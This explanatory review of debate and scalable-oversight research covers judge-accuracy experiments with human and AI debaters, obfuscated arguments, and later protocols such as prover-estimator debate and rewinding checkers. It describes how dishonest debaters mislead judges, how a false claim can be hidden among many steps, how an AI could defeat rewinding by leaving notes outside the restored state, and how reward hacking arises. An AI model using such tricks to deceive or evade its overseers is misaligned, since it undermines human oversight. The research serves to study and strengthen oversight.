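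Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The judge of a debate chooses between two digits, which is easier than choosing among ten, but the researchers offset this by counting an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

The liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it didn't have to, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players were search programs that could query the judge as they planned, so the experiment tested the game, not whether training would produce good debaters.

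### Judges who haven't read the story

Testing debate with people requires questions that have known answers but that the judge can't answer alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens. The judge sees the question and two possible answers but not the story. The debaters have the story and can show the judge short quotations, which the software marks as genuine. All 19 participants worked at New York University, and 12 were undergraduates on its debate team.

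For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, a set-up called consultancy. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues for a falsehood as well as it can and nobody contradicts it. An ordinary model would probably be right more than half the time, so the comparison puts consultancy at a disadvantage.

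*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question, with language models as the experts. Debates lasted three rounds, and transcripts were at most 900 words. Both people and language models served as judges. Of the 30 people recruited, 21 passed a screening stage.

| Study | Judges | Experts | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
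| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | Near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Language models | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 2023 study found a clear difference between debate and a single adviser only when humans did the arguing. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so unconvincing when it lied that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also used less than half as many quotations as people did and often repeated them. The statistical evidence for the difference with humans is modest (p = 0.04), and the conditions weren't fully controlled, because the researchers added the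 single-adviser test partway through.

Judges also had to say how sure they were, and their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Giving both answers 50% at the start scores −1. A judge who reaches 90% for the correct answer after continuing twice scores −0.25, but one who reaches 90% for the wrong answer scores −3.42. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those conditions, the average judge would have done better to say 50% and stop.

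In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In human debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of the mistakes, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the opening lies. As AI systems become more skilled, Michael and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble getting evidence out of dishonest advisers, and honest debaters to overlook less. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve as well.

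### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues tested what happens as debaters become more skilled. They used best-of-n sampling, where the debater generated up to 16 versions of each statement and another model chose the most persuasive one. That model couldn't see the story, so it was about as easy to fool as the judge.

When a single adviser became more persuasive in this way, the judge's accuracy fell, much as over-optimisation lowered the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But in debate, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent, presumably because the story contains more evidence for the correct answer.

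This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it comes from mild selection on one kind of question. The software also helped the judges by marking genuine quotations, and they knew to trust only those. No such tool exists for checking whether a business plan is sound.

### When there is no hidden text

Irving and colleagues proposed simulating debaters who are smarter than the judge by letting the debaters see something the judge can't. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". A debater can close a gap in knowledge by quoting what the judge can't see, but it isn't clear what a debater could show a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

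*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and others, compared the two situations using language models as judges. Debate helped when the answer was in an article that only the debaters could read, though less than letting the judge read the article. On other tasks, where the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

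Debate compared more favourably with a single adviser. When the model chose which answer to defend, as it would in real use, the judge's verdicts were less likely to reinforce wrong answers after a debate than after a consultation. The paper also found some evidence that judges become more accurate as the debaters become more capable.

What the judge can see may also explain why Parrish and others found no such benefit from debate in 2022, on the same set of reading questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that Parrish's judges could look briefly at the story, while Michael's never saw it. Michael's judges could also ask questions and decide when to stop.

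Engels and others (2025) studied the effect of the ability gap more generally. According to Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this work treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of the gap between the overseer and a model that may be misaligned. If success becomes less likely as the gap grows, a developer might use a chain of models, as in bootstrapping. But if each of five small steps succeeds 90% of the time and all of them have to succeed, the chain succeeds about 59% of the time, so it is better than a single large step only if the large step would succeed less often.

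### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters had many tricks, and the researchers found rules against most of them. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy can't fit its answer to the arguments made since.

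They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, their term for long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that some step must be wrong but neither knows which. To build one, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is false, and argues that it supports the conclusion. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.1%. The debater can then use the false ones to defend almost anything, without knowing which they are.

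The honest debater can only say there is a mistake somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge has time to check 20 at random, the judge finds the mistake 2% of the time. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about them, so the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factorised. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn that factorising is hard, but the arguments about physics contained no such clue.

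The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with real debaters, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to be correct despite a few flaws. They thought experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer they couldn't justify to a layperson step by step, because they rely on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. They suspected that the same problem limits amplification.

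### Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

Later protocols are meant to keep the theoretical guarantee with more realistic debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debaters, like the judge, to run in polynomial time. It treats a task as a computation that sometimes needs a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. The debaters can carry out the whole computation, and if they disagree, the judge needs only a few human answers to find out who is wrong.

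This assumes that the honest debater can write out the whole computation in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing this out can take far too many steps, even if the AI reached its answer through a short computation. The debaters then have to break the question into smaller ones and follow a single path, and obfuscated arguments arise at this point. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force an honest one to do work that may be far harder.

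Prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give each half of the false claim 50% without knowing where the factors are. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't show that the estimate is wrong. However, an honest prover's argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion, and some true claims may have no such argument.

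Debate also needs one of the two AIs to argue for the truth, and a developer may have no model that can be trusted to. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without the second AI. In general this is impossible. If the result depends on every human answer in the computation, the checker has to check all of them. Their main protocols therefore assume that the computation is robust, so that changing a small share of the human answers wouldn't change the result. (Another of their protocols allows any computation but requires the source of the answers to have a simple algebraic structure.)

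If changing up to 5% of the answers wouldn't change the result, an AI that reports a false result must have got more than 5% of them wrong. Checking 60 answers at random would then miss all the wrong ones less than 5% of the time, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million. The AI mustn't be able to change its answers once it knows which ones will be checked. Chen and colleagues prevent this partly by having the AI first send checksums, which are short codes calculated from all its answers.

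*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method. The checker saves the AI's state just after the AI has worked out its answers, asks for one of them, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The AI can't adjust an answer to fit earlier questions because the restored state has no record of them. Barnes and Christiano's saved copies work for the same reason. The protection fails if the AI can leave notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore.

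They tested their protocol on computations with up to 67 million judgements, replacing the person with a digit classifier like the one from the 2018 experiment. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgements at every computation size. For the largest computation, it took an eighth as long as doing the computation directly, not counting a one-time preparation step.

These protocols no longer need an honest debater, but they rely on robustness, which is a strong assumption. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That would guard against careless answers, but one unfair clause can still ruin an otherwise perfect contract. Barnes and Christiano had already counted robust arguments among those a judge can trust. The newer work makes that condition precise and much easier to use, but fragile arguments remain as hard to check as before.

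### Training with a weak judge

Most of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, not whether training a model on the judge's verdicts makes it more honest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win against copies of themselves.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a strong model on verdicts from a weaker judge that stays fixed throughout. The training signal contains no correct answers, so any improvement in the signal has to come from the debate. For outer alignment, the most important reported result is that debate training reduced reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task well.

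The paper also cites Huang and others (2024), who tested debate as a way to get better answers from an already trained model. On reasoning problems, debate did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. This isn't direct evidence against using debate in training. But a debate uses several responses for every question, so a fair test of debate in training should also compare it with simpler ways to use the same amount of computation.

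*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the kinds of mistakes judges make, testing five pairings of judge and debater in four formats. In 14 of the 20 combinations, at least 70% of the judge's errors were false positives, in which it accepted a wrong answer. These errors are more worrying in training because they reward the model for being wrong. In the weakest pairing, the judge rejected correct answers almost as often as it accepted wrong ones.

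Rebuttals added little in these tests. Judges who read the whole debate were wrong 8.3% to 22.4% of the time, depending on the pairing. When they read only the opening statements, the error rate changed by at most about one percentage point. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing a case for each side, and less from the rebuttals that the original argument for debate relies on.

### Judges who make mistakes

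Irving and colleagues planned to replace the human judge with a reward model in most debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that this substitution may lose what makes debate useful. The main finding, stated in the title, fits the gap between human and model judges in Khan and colleagues' results. However, the study's debaters were told to treat winning as the main objective and never to concede, while a debater in the 2018 proposal could choose the true answer from the start.

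*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that two advisers should try to resolve their disagreement instead of competing. In a debate, the sides never agree, so a judge too weak to follow the arguments has to guess and is right about half the time. The paper proves that collaboration does better if the judge is weak enough. The proof assumes both advisers are more capable than the judge and well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. This is a lot to assume about models that may be misaligned, since two advisers with the same false belief or the same hidden goal would also agree.

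The proofs for debate and single-prover protocols treat human answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for mistakes by the person checking an AI's claim. The person checks one detail at a time, rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for the person's mistakes. Five checks then let it through at most about 3% of the time, and ten at most about 0.1%. But each extra check could also reject a true claim. If the AI gives an adequate answer 98% of the time and the person checks it correctly 95% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed to pass all five checks only about 70% of the time, and all ten only about 49%. More checks also leave the person less attention for each one. Splitting up the work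 therefore helps only if each piece becomes much easier to check.

Someone has to supply these error rates for each task, but nobody has measured them for this protocol because its simulations used a language model in place of the person. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and combining their verdicts didn't give reliable results. A debate judge is in a similar position, because they see only one path and have to trust that the rest of the tree would have held up.

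### Use by AI companies

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that no frontier laboratory has been documented using debate or similar oversight protocols in production. Some laboratories may use them privately.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers who let models argue with each other mainly use the results as training data for weaker models. The survey gives two reasons for not using debate to supply rewards during training. Debate requires several turns from several models for every prompt, which makes training expensive. And if the debaters become much more capable than the judge, the judge may start to reward errors that seem plausible but are too sophisticated for it to follow.
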